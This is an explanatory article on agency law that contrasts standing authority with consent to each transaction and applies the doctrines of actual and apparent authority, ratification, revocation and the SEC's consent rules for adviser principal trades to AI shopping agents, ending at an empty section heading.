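# Standing authority and consent to each transaction: how the law treats delegation to agents

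## What is the difference between authorising an agent and approving a transaction?

Agency is the legal relationship in which one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal. Anyone the agent deals with on the principal's behalf, such as a shop, is a third party. The standard American definition comes from the *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) of the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors whose summaries of case law American courts often follow. Under that definition, the principal shows assent that the agent shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. None of this requires paperwork. *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency* (Kleinberger, 2011) explains that the consent may be formal or informal, express or implied, and that such relationships are found throughout business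 and outside it. A company's purchasing clerk is an agent, and so is a neighbour who buys someone's groceries with that person's money.

Technology companies use "AI agent" for a program that can carry out a task of several steps for a user, such as searching for a product, comparing prices and paying. The company that supplies the program is the agent platform. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons, so whether a program can be an agent in the legal sense is a separate question. Either way, the practical difficulty is deciding whether the principal consented to a particular purchase the agent made. The answer depends on what kind of consent the principal gave and on who is asking.

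### Two ways to consent

A principal grants standing authority in advance, and it covers a class of future transactions without further approval. Transaction-specific consent is the principal's approval of one identified transaction, normally including its amount and payee.

A click on "buy" is a simple example of transaction-specific consent. The page shows the item, the price and the seller, and the buyer approves only that purchase. Consent can also be transaction-specific when an agent is involved. For example, an assistant may present three flights and book the one the traveller picks.

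A tenant who sets up a standing order tells the bank once to pay the landlord 900 pounds on the first of every month, and the bank makes dozens of payments on that single instruction. The tenant consents long before most of the payments happen, but has fixed the payee, the sum and the dates, so the bank has nothing to decide. Many online payment arrangements fix less in advance. Amazon Pay's *Merchant agreements frequently asked questions (FAQ)* describes one in which a customer lets a merchant charge a stored payment method for a subscription, for a phone bill that varies with use, or for possible future purchases such as food deliveries. The customer can cancel the arrangement but does not approve each charge, and for the phone bill does not know the amount when giving permission.

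A shop manager has wide authority to decide what to stock, from which supplier and at what price, and the owner learns the details afterwards, if at all. Someone who lends a relative a card "for petrol" also grants standing authority, but its scope is defined only by those two spoken words, which the cashier at the petrol station never heard.

These cases differ less in the timing of consent than in how much choice they leave to the agent. The standing order and the manager's job both rest on authority granted in advance, but only the manager exercises judgement. The American law firm Goodwin, in *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, expects disputes over AI agents to arise where the agent has this kind of choice, over details the parties did not specify, because no user can list every contingency beforehand. A mandate, meaning a record of what the agent may do, for how long, within what limits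 and how the principal can revoke it, leaves fewer details unspecified but does not settle them all. Under standing authority, the principal controls the agent through the limits set at the start and the power to revoke later. With transaction-specific consent, the principal also has a veto at the moment of purchase.

### Three questions about one purchase

A person who dislikes what an agent bought will often call the purchase "unauthorised". Sheppard Mullin's *When AI Clicks "Pay"* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes the typical case, in which an AI agent misunderstands a user's preferences and buys a more expensive product. The user regards the charge as unauthorised, while the bank and the merchant regard it as a valid payment made by the user's own agent. They may all be using the word correctly, because it can refer to three separate questions, each between different people.

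*Does the purchase bind the principal to the seller?* If it does, they have a contract, and the principal owes the price and takes the goods on the seller's terms. The answer depends on the part of agency law that governs an agent's dealings with third parties, which Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls outward-looking. An agent can bind the principal through actual authority, which rests on what the principal told the agent or led the agent to believe, or through apparent authority, which rests on what the principal's conduct led the seller to believe. So the principal's private instructions to the agent do not always determine whether the purchase is binding.

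The issuer, which is the bank or firm that provides the payer's card or account, must usually refund an unauthorised payment. Payment law and card network rules have their own definitions of when a payment counts as made without the payer's authority. A payment can fall outside those definitions even if the payer never wanted the goods.

In a card payment, the payer, or an agent acting for the payer, gives card details to the merchant. The merchant sends them to its own bank, which passes a request through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the card's issuer. The issuer approves or declines the request, usually within seconds, and the money for an approved payment later travels back along the same route to the merchant. The request ordinarily includes the amount and the merchant's identity, but not the list of goods or anything the user told the agent. In some newer systems the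 network supplies a payment token, a substitute card number that keeps the real one from both the merchant and the agent, as The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* describes. When a payer disputes a charge, the issuer can credit the payer and reclaim the sum through the network from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant. Because of this process, called a chargeback, the merchant often bears the loss when the issuer refunds the payer.

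*Does the agent, or the agent's supplier, owe the principal anything?* This question concerns the duties that principal and agent owe each other, not the seller or the issuer. Under the American Law Institute's text, an agent must act only within its actual authority and must comply with the principal's lawful instructions. A human agent who breaks these duties can face a claim from the principal. A program has no money and no legal personality, so the user of an AI agent will look to the agent platform, and the platform's terms matter a great deal. According to Futurism's *Damaged Goods*, the American retailer Target added a clause saying that it does not guarantee that a shopping agent will act exactly as the user intends, and telling customers to review their orders regularly. A spokesperson linked the clause to the coming use of Google's assistant Gemini and added that customers could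 still try to return what they had bought. Returns are an ordinary seller's remedy, and offering them leaves open whether anyone is responsible for the agent's mistake.

The three answers can differ. Suppose the owner of a shop tells the manager never to order more than 500 pounds of stock at once, and the manager orders 2,000 pounds' worth from a regular supplier who doesn't know about the cap, paying from the shop's account. The owner may well have to honour the order and may get nothing back from the bank, but have a good claim against the manager. The pattern is reversed when a thief uses a stolen card. The purchase does not normally bind the cardholder, the issuer will usually refund the payment, and there is no agent who owed the cardholder obedience. Goodwin also separates the disputes. It reads American law as largely settled between a user and the bank, with the serious uncertainty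 between a user and the agent platform.

The seller and the agent platform can be the same company, as when Amazon's own assistant buys from Amazon. When Meta's agent Muse buys from Walmart, they are different companies with separate terms. Google's position on the shopping cart it built into Gemini is that the brand remains ultimately responsible for the sale, however the customer pays, according to Infobae's *Google lanzó un carrito de compras con IA* (2026).

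### Three purchases for one household

For example, a user tells an AI agent to keep the household stocked, spend up to $300 a month and ask before buying anything over $80. The user gives these instructions only to the agent, not to the shops, and the agent pays with a card the user has stored for the purpose. In one month, the agent makes three purchases without asking.

- Purchase A is $60 of laundry detergent.
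- Purchase B is a $140 blender.
- Purchase C is $75 of printer ink, which the shop does not take back, for a printer that the user does not own.

The purchases total $275, so the agent stays within the monthly limit. Purchase B breaks the instruction to ask. A and C are both under $80. The user never mentioned printers or non-returnable goods.

This example is realistic. A Walmart executive described almost the same household at an investor conference in March 2026, according to the transcript in Walmart's *Morgan Stanley TMT Conference 2026* (2026). The executive said that people buy many things every week and that AI can put those purchases "on autopilot", so that nobody discovers on laundry day that the detergent has run out.

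### Where current products stand

Products that shop for people differ in how much they do without the user's approval. Sheppard Mullin, writing in February 2026, found that the most common kind finds and compares products and prepares the checkout, but the user must explicitly approve the payment. More autonomous systems complete a purchase once the user's preset conditions are met, and the most autonomous are agents to which the user gives only a goal.

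Anthropic's Claude Duet, which works in the background across a user's apps, is among the more cautious agents. It makes online purchases with the user's approval, according to The Straits Times in *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet requires a security check for every transaction, CNA's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, letting AI agents pay for purchases* reported in November 2026. With Amazon's Scheduled Actions, a customer can have the assistant restock pet food every month, or add a sunscreen to the cart if its price drops to $10, but Amazon says the customer then reviews the cart and checks out. Visa thought in June 2026 that for most agent purchases, the agent would at first send a notification and the consumer would approve the purchase, Fortune (2026) reported.

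Walmart's Agent Profiles, introduced in October 2026 in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026), let customers choose how much authority to give an AI agent. Each agent gets its own profile inside the customer's Walmart account, which keeps its purchases separate from the customer's own. The customer can require approval for every purchase or set a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200, up to which the agent may spend without asking each time. The customer can also withdraw the agent's access whenever they like. Walmart likened a profile to the extra card that a credit card holder can get for somebody else. It also resembles lending a card to a relative, except that there is a record, which Walmart holds.

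Muse began buying at Walmart on these terms on 23 November 2026, in an invitation-only test, according to etailment's *Walmart* (2026), a German trade report. Inside a gateway that Walmart controls, the agent may complete the checkout on its own if it keeps to the customer's limits, though Walmart can still demand a further approval. Outside the gateway, Walmart requires a human to approve every purchase an agent makes. The seller therefore knows the limits, unlike the shops in the household example. This will matter when a seller argues that it reasonably believed the agent had authority.

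Amazon's Auto Buy goes further in one respect, because the customer need not approve anything at the moment of purchase. The customer picks a product and a target price or discount and ticks "Auto Buy", and the order goes through if the price falls far enough, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon's shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you*, which tested the feature under the assistant's earlier name. ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts* adds that the system checks prices every 30 minutes, pays with the customer's default card, ships to the default address, and keeps a request active for up to six months unless the customer cancels it. The customer has 24 hours after a purchase to back out.

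In another respect, though, Auto Buy is closer to a click on "buy" than a Walmart spending limit is. The Auto Buy customer has chosen the headphones, knows the seller and has named the price, leaving only the day open. A customer who gives an agent $100 to spend at Walmart has fixed the shop and the sum but left the choice of goods to the agent. Ranking products by whether somebody presses a button at the end would miss this difference, and the choice of goods is what goes wrong in purchase C.

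Google is preparing a more autonomous agent, Gemini Spark. Infobae reported in October 2026 that a user would give it criteria such as a brand, a model and a maximum price, and that it would then find and buy the product without human intervention. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, thinks the whole market will and should move in this direction. Wagman (2026) argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only "a faster checkout button", and that once approval moves from the transaction to the instruction, the assumption that a human decides at the moment of paying no longer holds. The user in the household example has already moved most of the approval to the instruction, which names no product, brand or shop. The only consent to individual transactions that remains is the agent's duty to ask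 above $80. Visa and OpenAI planned to let users set similar thresholds, along with spending caps and restrictions on merchants, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*.

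## When does a general grant of authority bind the principal to each act?

A user who tells an assistant to keep the household stocked individually approves almost none of the purchases that follow, but agency law binds the user to every purchase within that instruction without further approval. It is harder to decide which purchases the instruction covers, and what happens when a shop doesn't know its limits. Judges developed these rules in disputes between people and firms, and lawyers disagree about whether a program can be an agent, so for now this example assumes the assistant is human.

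### One consent, many transactions

Under the American Law Institute's definition of agency, the principal consents to a relationship rather than to specific purchases. Deborah DeMott, the chief drafter of the Third Restatement, writes in *Defining agency and its scope* (2015) that this consent is "an advance expression of the principal's will" and need not be renewed for each deal. It remains in effect while the agent negotiates and binds the principal to any transaction within its scope, even one the principal no longer wants.

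A principal's consent may cover everything the agent does on the principal's behalf, according to DeMott's *Ratification*, and even a principal who authorises only one deal need not settle its terms. But if the agent wants to do something disloyal, such as selling the agent's own goods to the principal, the principal must consent specifically to that act or that type of act.

In exchange, the principal keeps control. The principal can give new instructions at any time, and the agent must interpret all instructions according to what the principal would want when the agent acts. For example, an assistant who has ordered dishwasher tablets every month for a year should stop when the principal gets rid of the dishwasher, even if nobody mentions tablets.

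### How far actual authority reaches

Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, an agent has actual authority for an act if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the agent to do it. That belief must fit what the principal has conveyed to the agent by words or conduct. Under section 2.02, actual authority covers the acts that the principal's words and conduct designate or imply, and also acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, gives the example of an agent told to drive a package across the country. The agent may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, although the principal never mentioned petrol.

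If the agent knows what the principal means by a word in an instruction, that meaning governs. Otherwise the agent must read the instruction as a reasonable person in the agent's position would, considering the context, the facts the agent knows and the agent's duty of loyalty. So an assistant who knows that "the usual coffee" means decaffeinated has no authority to buy regular coffee, even if a stranger would naturally read the phrase that way.

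An agent's reasonable guess about the principal's tastes does not confer authority if it isn't based on anything the principal conveyed. In another of Open Casebook's examples, an administrative assistant reads a magazine article, buys the boss a $5 coffee and asks the seller to bill the boss. The assistant probably lacks actual authority, because the idea came from the magazine. Open Casebook does not settle whether making someone an administrative assistant might itself convey permission to fetch coffee.

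An agent who buys something usually has to accept the seller's terms, and the scope of the agent's authority limits which terms the agent can accept. Suppose Paul asks Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books. Adam may sign a purchase agreement, since Paul could hardly expect to get the books without one. But if the seller is someone who bullied Paul at school, and the agreement includes a clause sending Paul's claims for the bullying to arbitration, Adam has no authority to sign it and the seller cannot enforce it against Paul. Open Casebook compares this to a real case in which a tax and estate-planning lawyer signed an arbitration agreement contained in a client's hospital admission form. The court held that the lawyer lacked authority to sign the arbitration agreement.

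Terms that concern the goods themselves are harder for the buyer to avoid. *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (American Law Institute, 2018) describes a case in which roofers ordered, opened and installed shingles with contract terms printed on the packaging. The federal appeals court held that those terms bound the homeowners, who had not opened the packages themselves. A person who leaves the shopping to somebody else may therefore accept conditions without ever seeing them.

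Ambiguous instructions generally count against the principal who gave them. The usual authority is *Ireland v. Livingston*, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 1872. As an American court explained in *Kinnear v. Powell*, if the words are ambiguous and the agent in good faith adopts a reading they permit, the principal cannot disown the result by claiming to have meant something else. The Restatement's standard is a little more demanding, since it requires the agent's reading to be reasonable in context. That context includes how easily the agent could have asked, so an agent who had to wait weeks for a reply by letter had a better excuse for guessing than one who can phone.

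### What the third party may believe

Apparent authority, under section 2.03, protects the third party. It exists when the third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. A salesperson therefore cannot create it by saying "I'm allowed to sign for the company".

The principal need not have said anything to the third party directly. The Third Restatement treats placing someone in a position that customarily carries certain authority as a manifestation, as DeMott explains in *The Contours and Composition of Agency Doctrine*. An owner who installs a shop manager shows suppliers that the manager may order stock. Conduct over time can have the same effect. If a householder has paid a grocer every month, without complaint, for orders placed by the householder's assistant, the grocer may reasonably assume that the next order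 is authorized too.

In most dealings actual and apparent authority coincide, and apparent authority spares the third party from having to prove what the principal and agent said to each other privately. The two differ when the principal limits the agent's authority and the third party doesn't know about the limit. DeMott calls it a basic point that such limits do not bind third parties who are unaware of them. A third party who knows of the limit can't reasonably believe the agent may exceed it, and so is not protected.

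### Hidden limits and general agents

Earlier American law dealt with hidden limits on authority by dividing agents into two classes. Section 3 of the Second Restatement (1958) defined a general agent as one the principal authorises to conduct a series of transactions "involving a continuity of service". A special agent conducts a single transaction, or a series without that continuity. A shop manager and a household's regular shopper are general agents, while someone a collector sends to buy one painting is a special agent. The distinction mattered because a general agent could bind the principal by doing what such agents usually do, even against orders, if the third party reasonably believed the agent was authorised and had no notice of the restriction.

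The Third Restatement drops the formal distinction between general and special agents. It acknowledges that many court decisions use the terms but treats the underlying circumstances as more important than the labels. Some advisers to the first Restatement took a similar view in 1928, and one observed that the distinction was only evidence of the position the agent held. An agent's continuing role still helps a third party, because it makes the third party's belief in the agent's authority more reasonable.

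All of this assumes that the third party knows there is a principal. In *Watteau v. Fenwick*, an English case decided in December 1892 and reported in 1893, the supplier did not. A man named Humble had sold his beerhouse, the Victoria Hotel in Stockton-on-Tees, to a firm of brewers and stayed on as manager, with his name still on the licence and over the door. The brewers allowed him to buy only bottled ales and mineral waters and supplied everything else themselves. Humble nevertheless bought cigars and Bovril on credit for years from the supplier, which thought he was the owner. When the supplier learned that the brewers owned the business, it sued them and won 22 pounds, 12 shillings and sixpence.

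On appeal, the brewers argued that Humble had neither kind of authority, because they had forbidden the purchases and had never held him out as their agent to a supplier who didn't know they existed. Mr Justice Wills held that a principal is liable for every act within the authority usually given to that kind of agent, whatever private limits the two have agreed. Otherwise, he reasoned, an owner who stayed hidden could always defeat suppliers' claims with a secret restriction. He compared the brewers to a dormant partner, who cannot escape a firm's ordinary business debts by citing a private agreement with the active partner.

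According to Rogers (2004), in *A Case harshly treated*, academics have condemned the decision ever since because it made a hidden principal liable for something the principal had expressly forbidden. Most judges in Britain and the Commonwealth have distinguished the case or ignored it, though none had overruled it when Rogers wrote. The objection has force, because the supplier had trusted only Humble to pay and gained a second debtor by chance. But the brewers chose an arrangement in which Humble looked like the owner, and the cigars went into their business.

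American lawyers argued over almost the same facts. In 1928, the drafters of the first Restatement considered a grocery manager whose principal had forbidden him to buy sugar, but who bought some on credit from a seller who had never heard of the business. According to DeMott, Floyd Mechem, the leading American writer on agency, thought the principal was not liable. Warren Seavey, who soon succeeded him as chief drafter, thought the principal was. When the drafters changed the example so that the manager traded under his own name, as Humble had, every adviser who answered would have held the principal liable, though they disagreed about why.

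Seavey reasoned that whoever controls a business and benefits from it should pay for its foreseeable consequences. The Second Restatement turned this idea into the doctrine of inherent agency power, a power to bind the principal that arises "solely from the agency relation". The doctrine proved too broad. In 2000, Indiana's highest court used it to hold a company to a contract its president had signed, even though the other side knew from earlier dealings that the president had needed the board's approval for comparable deals. DeMott objects that the doctrine labelled a group of results without giving a reason for any of them.

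The Third Restatement abandoned inherent agency power in 2006 and kept a narrower rule for undisclosed principals. Under section 2.06(2), an undisclosed principal cannot rely on private instructions that reduce the agent's authority below what a third party would reasonably have expected had it known of the principal. The supplier of cigars could win under that rule. Where a grocer's manager openly represents the owner, apparent authority binds the owner, because the owner put the manager in the job.

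### Written powers of attorney

Courts have been much stricter about powers of attorney, the formal documents that set out what an agent may do. In 1893, the Privy Council, the London court that heard appeals from British colonies, decided two claims by Quebec banks against the firm of Bryant, Powis and Bryant, and ruled that a power to borrow money must be express. In a later case summarised by Casemine, a moneylender's agent had guaranteed other people's loans. The court cited the 1893 decision for the wider principle that an agent's authority under a power of attorney must be found within the document.

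A power of attorney often ends by allowing the agent to do "all other acts", or something similar. According to *Secretarial practice*, an old British handbook, these general words cover only the unspecified acts that become necessary for the document's main purpose. An opening statement of purpose, such as that the principal is going abroad, also limits the wording that follows.

The leading example of an agent who ignored that purpose is *Reckitt v Barnett Pembroke and Slater Ltd* (1929). Sir Harold Reckitt gave his solicitor, Lord Terrington, a power of attorney and wrote to his bank allowing Terrington to draw cheques on his account "without restriction". Terrington bought himself a car with one of Reckitt's cheques. A majority of the Court of Appeal thought that the letter to the bank covered this, but the law lords reversed the decision, and the car dealers had to repay Reckitt. An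 attorney's job is to manage the principal's affairs, and the attorney cannot give away the principal's property without a clear power to do so.

The principal in *Watteau* had to pay for a forbidden purchase, while Reckitt recovered his money although his letter contained no restriction. The main difference is what the seller could see. The cigar supplier in *Watteau* saw a man running what looked like his own hotel. In *Reckitt*, the car dealers received a cheque that Terrington had signed as Reckitt's attorney to pay for Terrington's car. *Secretarial practice* concludes that a third party cannot rely on apparent authority where the agent is plainly acting for the agent's private purposes.

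A written mandate can also help the third party. According to the same handbook, the Privy Council in the *Bryant* case approved the principle that a third party may treat apparent authority as real authority. If the principal's document permits an act, a seller who reads it need not worry about a contrary instruction the principal gave the agent over the phone. A principal who puts limits in writing should therefore include all of them in the version sellers will see.

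### Approval after the event

A principal can also adopt a purchase that the agent had no authority to make. Section 4.01 of the Restatement, as the American Law Institute quotes it, defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". The ratified act has the same effect as if the agent had actual authority from the start.

Ratification requires much more specific consent than a standing grant does. The principal can authorise a whole class of future purchases without knowing anything about them, but has to know the material facts of a past purchase to ratify it (section 4.06). The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification*, for federal courts in the western United States, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by a principal with full knowledge of the relevant events. The approval must also concern the act in question. DeMott describes a Colorado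 case, *Siener v. Zeff* (2008), in which a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The client recovered the same amount from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers, and the other driver's insurer argued that this ratified the settlement. The court refused to treat it as ratification without investigating further, since nothing the client signed suggested that taking the fund's money would approve the settlement.

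A principal also cannot ratify everything in advance. Reckitt's power of attorney contained a promise to ratify whatever Terrington did under it, and a bank that had taken other stolen cheques relied on this clause. The judges rejected the argument and observed that ratification in advance seems to contradict the idea of ratification.

A principal can ratify an agent's act without announcing it. According to Harris, in *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, courts may attribute the act to a principal who knows the material facts and then approves it, tries to take advantage of it or waits too long to object. The notes to California's standard jury instruction *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* add that a principal cannot accept the benefits of a transaction and reject the rest. Silence is weaker evidence of ratification, but past dealings may strengthen it. In *International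 Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), the High Court of Australia found that a clause about the principals' approval in the agents' written terms could allow the agents to make provisional contracts, which would bind the principals unless they objected within a reasonable time. A jury could then infer assent from silence. An agent who messages "ordering this tomorrow unless you say no" similarly treats silence as assent.

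This power gives the principal an advantage over the seller, because a principal who learns of an unauthorised purchase can watch prices before deciding whether to adopt it. American law reduces the advantage by letting the third party withdraw before the principal ratifies. In English law, ratification is retroactive and overrides an earlier attempt to withdraw. German law lets the third party demand an answer, and a principal who does not reply within two weeks can no longer ratify.

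Ratification ordinarily also releases the agent from liability to the principal for exceeding authority. American law makes an exception for a principal who ratifies only to avoid a loss. DeMott's example is a principal whose agent lent money without permission. If the borrower becomes insolvent, the principal can claim repayment in the bankruptcy and still sue the agent.

### How authority ends

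Sections 3.06 to 3.10 of the Restatement set out how actual authority ends. The agent's death ends it at once. If the principal dies or permanently loses mental capacity, the authority ends when the agent has notice of it, although a written power can provide that the authority survives incapacity. The parties can also agree on an end date. Even without one, authority ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. For example, a household assistant who learns that the family has moved abroad should stop ordering groceries without being told.

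The principal can also revoke the authority, even after promising not to. The revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. A power given as security, such as one that a borrower grants to protect a lender, is an exception. It exists for the lender's benefit and can survive the borrower's attempt to revoke it.

Revocation does not by itself end apparent authority, which under section 3.11 lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority. Suppose the user dismisses the assistant on Monday, and on Tuesday the assistant places the usual order with the usual grocer on the household's account. The assistant has no actual authority, because it knows the job is over, but the grocer does not know this and can probably hold the user to the order. Lawyers call this lingering authority. Mechem's original approach to the first Restatement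 did not allow actual and apparent authority to exist side by side, so the drafters had to revise their theory to fit it.

Users can therefore protect themselves by telling the grocer as well as the assistant, and by recovering the card. If the seller keeps the record of the agent's permissions, a single message notifies both. For example, a customer who cancels an agent's access in a Walmart Agent Profile also notifies Walmart.

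### Three purchases by a human assistant

Suppose a human assistant with the user's card made the three household purchases, under the same $300 monthly limit and the same duty to ask about any purchase above $80.

Purchase A, the $60 of detergent, is within the assistant's actual authority because detergent is an ordinary household supply and the purchase fits both limits. The user is bound to the shop even though nobody asked them about this purchase. A preference for another brand doesn't change this unless the assistant knew, or should have inferred, that the user wanted that brand.

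Purchase B, the $140 blender, is outside actual authority because the assistant should have asked. It is also doubtful whether a blender counts as keeping a household "stocked", unless it replaced a broken one. The shop may still hold the user to the sale. If the shop knew it was dealing with someone's assistant, it must show apparent authority, which must come from something the user did, such as providing the card or paying for similar orders before. A shop with a long history of such orders has a better case than one that has never heard of the user. If the shop took the assistant for an ordinary customer, the rule about hidden principals applies, and the $80 limit will not help the user if a shopper in that role would normally have authority to buy a blender.

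If the user sees the receipt and then keeps using the blender, they have probably ratified the purchase and can no longer complain that the assistant failed to ask. Using it does not ratify the purchase if the user wrongly believes it cost $60, because the price is a material fact. In both cases, the assistant broke the instruction when it bought the blender.

Purchase C, the $75 of printer ink, breaks neither limit. It was a mistake, because the user owns no such printer. Under section 2.02, whether the assistant had actual authority depends on whether it read the instruction reasonably, given what it knew. If the user's employer had lent the user a printer, and the assistant had copied the model number from it, the assistant could reasonably believe that the user wanted more ink, since households with printers run out of it. The purchase would then be within actual authority, even though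 the user would have said no. The answer would be different if the assistant had helped take the old printer to the tip last month, or had bought the ink because it was on special offer, like the coffee in the magazine.

By setting an $80 threshold for asking, the user implied that the assistant need not ask about cheaper purchases, and an assistant who relied on that has a fair argument. But the threshold concerned price and did not permit the assistant to guess whether the household owned a printer. The assistant also had reason to check first because the shop would not take the ink back. A court could reasonably go either way on slightly different facts.

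The shop's position hardly depends on whether the assistant read the instruction reasonably. It sold ordinary household goods at an ordinary price to someone with the user's card, so even if the assistant lacked actual authority, the shop could probably hold the user to the purchase under apparent authority or the rule about hidden principals. The reasonableness of the reading matters between the user and the assistant. If the reading was reasonable, the assistant acted within actual authority, and the user cannot claim otherwise. If it was unreasonable, the assistant broke the duty to act only within actual authority, and the user can claim the price of the ink. The user could probably sell the unopened cartridges online without losing that claim, since the sale would only be meant to reduce the loss.

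## When does the law require consent to the particular transaction?

The household assistant had no stake in any of the three purchases. Now suppose the grocer pays the assistant 5 per cent of every order. The user still needs the detergent, but the instruction to keep it stocked does not cover the commission. American agency law requires the user to consent to the commission separately. Under other rules, a general grant of authority is not enough for an agent to give away the principal's money, mortgage the principal's house or sell a client shares that the agent owns.

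These rules differ in how specific the authorization must be. Many require only an express grant, meaning one that names the class of acts. A principal can give an express grant years in advance, so it is still standing authority. Very few of the rules require consent to the particular transaction.

### Consent to a conflict of interest

Section 8.02 of the American Law Institute's Restatement forbids an agent to take a material benefit, such as the grocer's 5 per cent, from a third party in connection with the principal's transactions. Section 8.03 forbids an agent to deal with the principal as the other party to a transaction or on that party's behalf. The principal can consent to either under section 8.06, but the agent must seek that consent in good faith, deal fairly and disclose the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgement. The consent must also concern a specific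 transaction, or a specified type of transaction that one could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship.

"Buy whatever you think best" doesn't excuse any conflict of interest, because it doesn't specify a type of conflict. If the user specifies one, as in "You may use shops that pay you a commission," and knows the relevant facts, the assistant need not ask again before each order.

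Under section 181 of the German Civil Code, an agent has no power to make a contract between the principal and the agent personally, or between the principal and somebody else whom the agent also represents, unless the principal permits it or the contract merely performs an existing obligation. The principal can give this permission for all future contracts, as German companies often do for their managing directors in the articles of association. Article 1161 of the French Civil Code has a similar prohibition for agents of individuals, unless the principal authorises or ratifies the contract.

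Whether Section 181 applies depends only on who acts for each side. It applies to an agent who signs for both parties, even at a fair price, but not to one who signs only for the buyer and takes a commission from the seller.

### Buying from one's own investment adviser

Under section 206(3) of the US Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an adviser selling a client a security from the adviser's own holdings, or buying one from the client, must disclose this in writing before the transaction is complete and obtain the client's consent to "such transaction". The industry calls these principal trades, but "own-account trades" is clearer because the adviser is the client's agent.

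The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the Act, has long read those two words literally. In 1945 its general counsel said that a blanket consent in the agreement between adviser and client was not enough, and that the adviser needed consent to each separate trade.

The reasons go back to the Senate hearings of 1940, where David Schenker, a lawyer for the SEC, said the Commission wanted to stop all self-dealing between advisers and clients. According to the SEC (1998), Congress chose to require disclosure and consent instead of banning the practice. The SEC's *Temporary Rule Regarding Principal Trades With Certain Advisory Clients* (2007) says Congress seems to have worried most that advisers would "dump" securities on clients when they could not sell them elsewhere or expected them to fall. The SEC adds that nobody negotiates the terms of such a trade at arm's length,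 because the adviser can set or influence the price. An adviser is ordinarily supposed to get the client a good price, but when it sells from its own account, it keeps every dollar the client overpays.

A blanket consent also comes too early to be informed. In 1945 the general counsel listed the minimum facts a client needed, including what the adviser had paid for the security and whether a better price was available elsewhere. These facts don't exist yet when the client signs the account agreement. The SEC later relaxed the list, so an adviser must disclose each item only if it is material to the trade.

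In its 1998 interpretation, the SEC accepted consent given after the adviser executes the trade but before settlement, when the securities and money change hands. By then the adviser can state the actual price. But the client must be free to refuse, and the SEC doubted that a client was free if refusing meant paying for any fall in the security's value since execution. Firms told the SEC in 2007 that they would not trade on such terms, because a client could wait to see how the market moved and then refuse. A principal deciding whether to ratify an unauthorised purchase has the same advantage over the seller.

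Consent to each trade protects the client only if the person consenting is independent and knows the facts. An investment fund needs someone to consent for it, and Mintz's *A Committee of Fund Manager Personnel* (2014), a law firm's note, warns that a committee of the manager's own staff may not be able to do so. Asaro (2026), in *SEC Charges Credit Fund Adviser Over Principal Transaction Pricing Practices*, describes a case in which an independent agent was misled. In early 2020, an adviser sold loans to its own funds at its usual price without checking whether the pandemic had reduced their value. An outside agent hired to consent for the funds did so after the adviser certified that it believed the price was fair in current conditions. The SEC found that the adviser had misled the agent and charged the adviser under the Act's anti-fraud provisions, but not with a breach of section 206(3).

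### The exception for cross trades

An adviser can also have a conflict without owning the security. In an agency cross trade, the adviser or an affiliated firm acts as broker for both the client and the other party, and may collect a commission from each. Section 206(3) covers these trades too, but Rule 206(3)-2 lets the client agree to them in advance, in what the SEC calls "a blanket consent".

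Under the rule, which FindLaw reproduces, the adviser must disclose in writing, before the client signs, that it will take commissions from both sides and may have divided loyalties. It must then send the client a confirmation of every such trade and, at least once a year, a statement of how many there were and how much the adviser earned from them. Each of these documents must state that the client can revoke consent at any time. The adviser may not use the rule for a trade that it recommended to both the buyer and the seller.

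The SEC attributes the conflict in agency trades mainly to the adviser's incentive to earn extra pay, whereas own-account trades create a risk that the adviser will manipulate prices or dump unwanted securities on clients. The SEC does not apply section 206(3) to an agency trade between two of an adviser's clients if the adviser earns only its ordinary advisory fee. The rule for agency trades is probably softer because a client can understand a commission in advance and check it later on a statement, whereas an inflated price is hard to spot even after the trade.

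### The industry's case against asking each time

Trade-by-trade consent is burdensome, and the securities industry has complained about it for decades. Firms told the SEC in 2007 that many of them made tens of thousands of trades a day for their own accounts and had no automated way to collect consent. Many did not offer such trades to advisory clients, who therefore lost access to some bonds that brokers sell mainly from their own inventory.

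SIFMA, the industry's main trade association, renewed the complaint in its *Request for regulatory relief for principal transactions by investment advisers* (2025). The request proposes a single written consent, given after full disclosure and revocable at any time, with a confirmation of each trade. It argues that clients who give an adviser full discretion usually do not want to be asked about each trade. It also points out that brokers who sell from their own inventory must disclose this but do not need consent, and that market prices are far more visible than they were in 1940.

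As evidence, SIFMA cites a temporary rule that relaxed the requirement from 2007 to 2016 without any reported harm to investors. The rule let advisers make the disclosure for each trade orally instead of in writing, but they still had to obtain consent to every trade, on top of a general written consent. It also excluded discretionary accounts, because the SEC reasoned that clients who had handed over control might not be involved enough to protect themselves from an adviser who took advantage. The rule therefore didn't test the change SIFMA now wants, and it left out the clients for whom SIFMA says individual consent makes least sense.

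Someone who hires an adviser to stop thinking about investments will find repeated requests for consent annoying, and may approve them without reading. But such a client is also the least likely to notice a bad trade later. The SEC's agenda of planned rules for July 2026, which Proskauer's *SEC 2026 Agenda* (2026) reprints, has no item on section 206(3), although the SEC could grant an exemption without one.

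### Discretionary brokerage accounts

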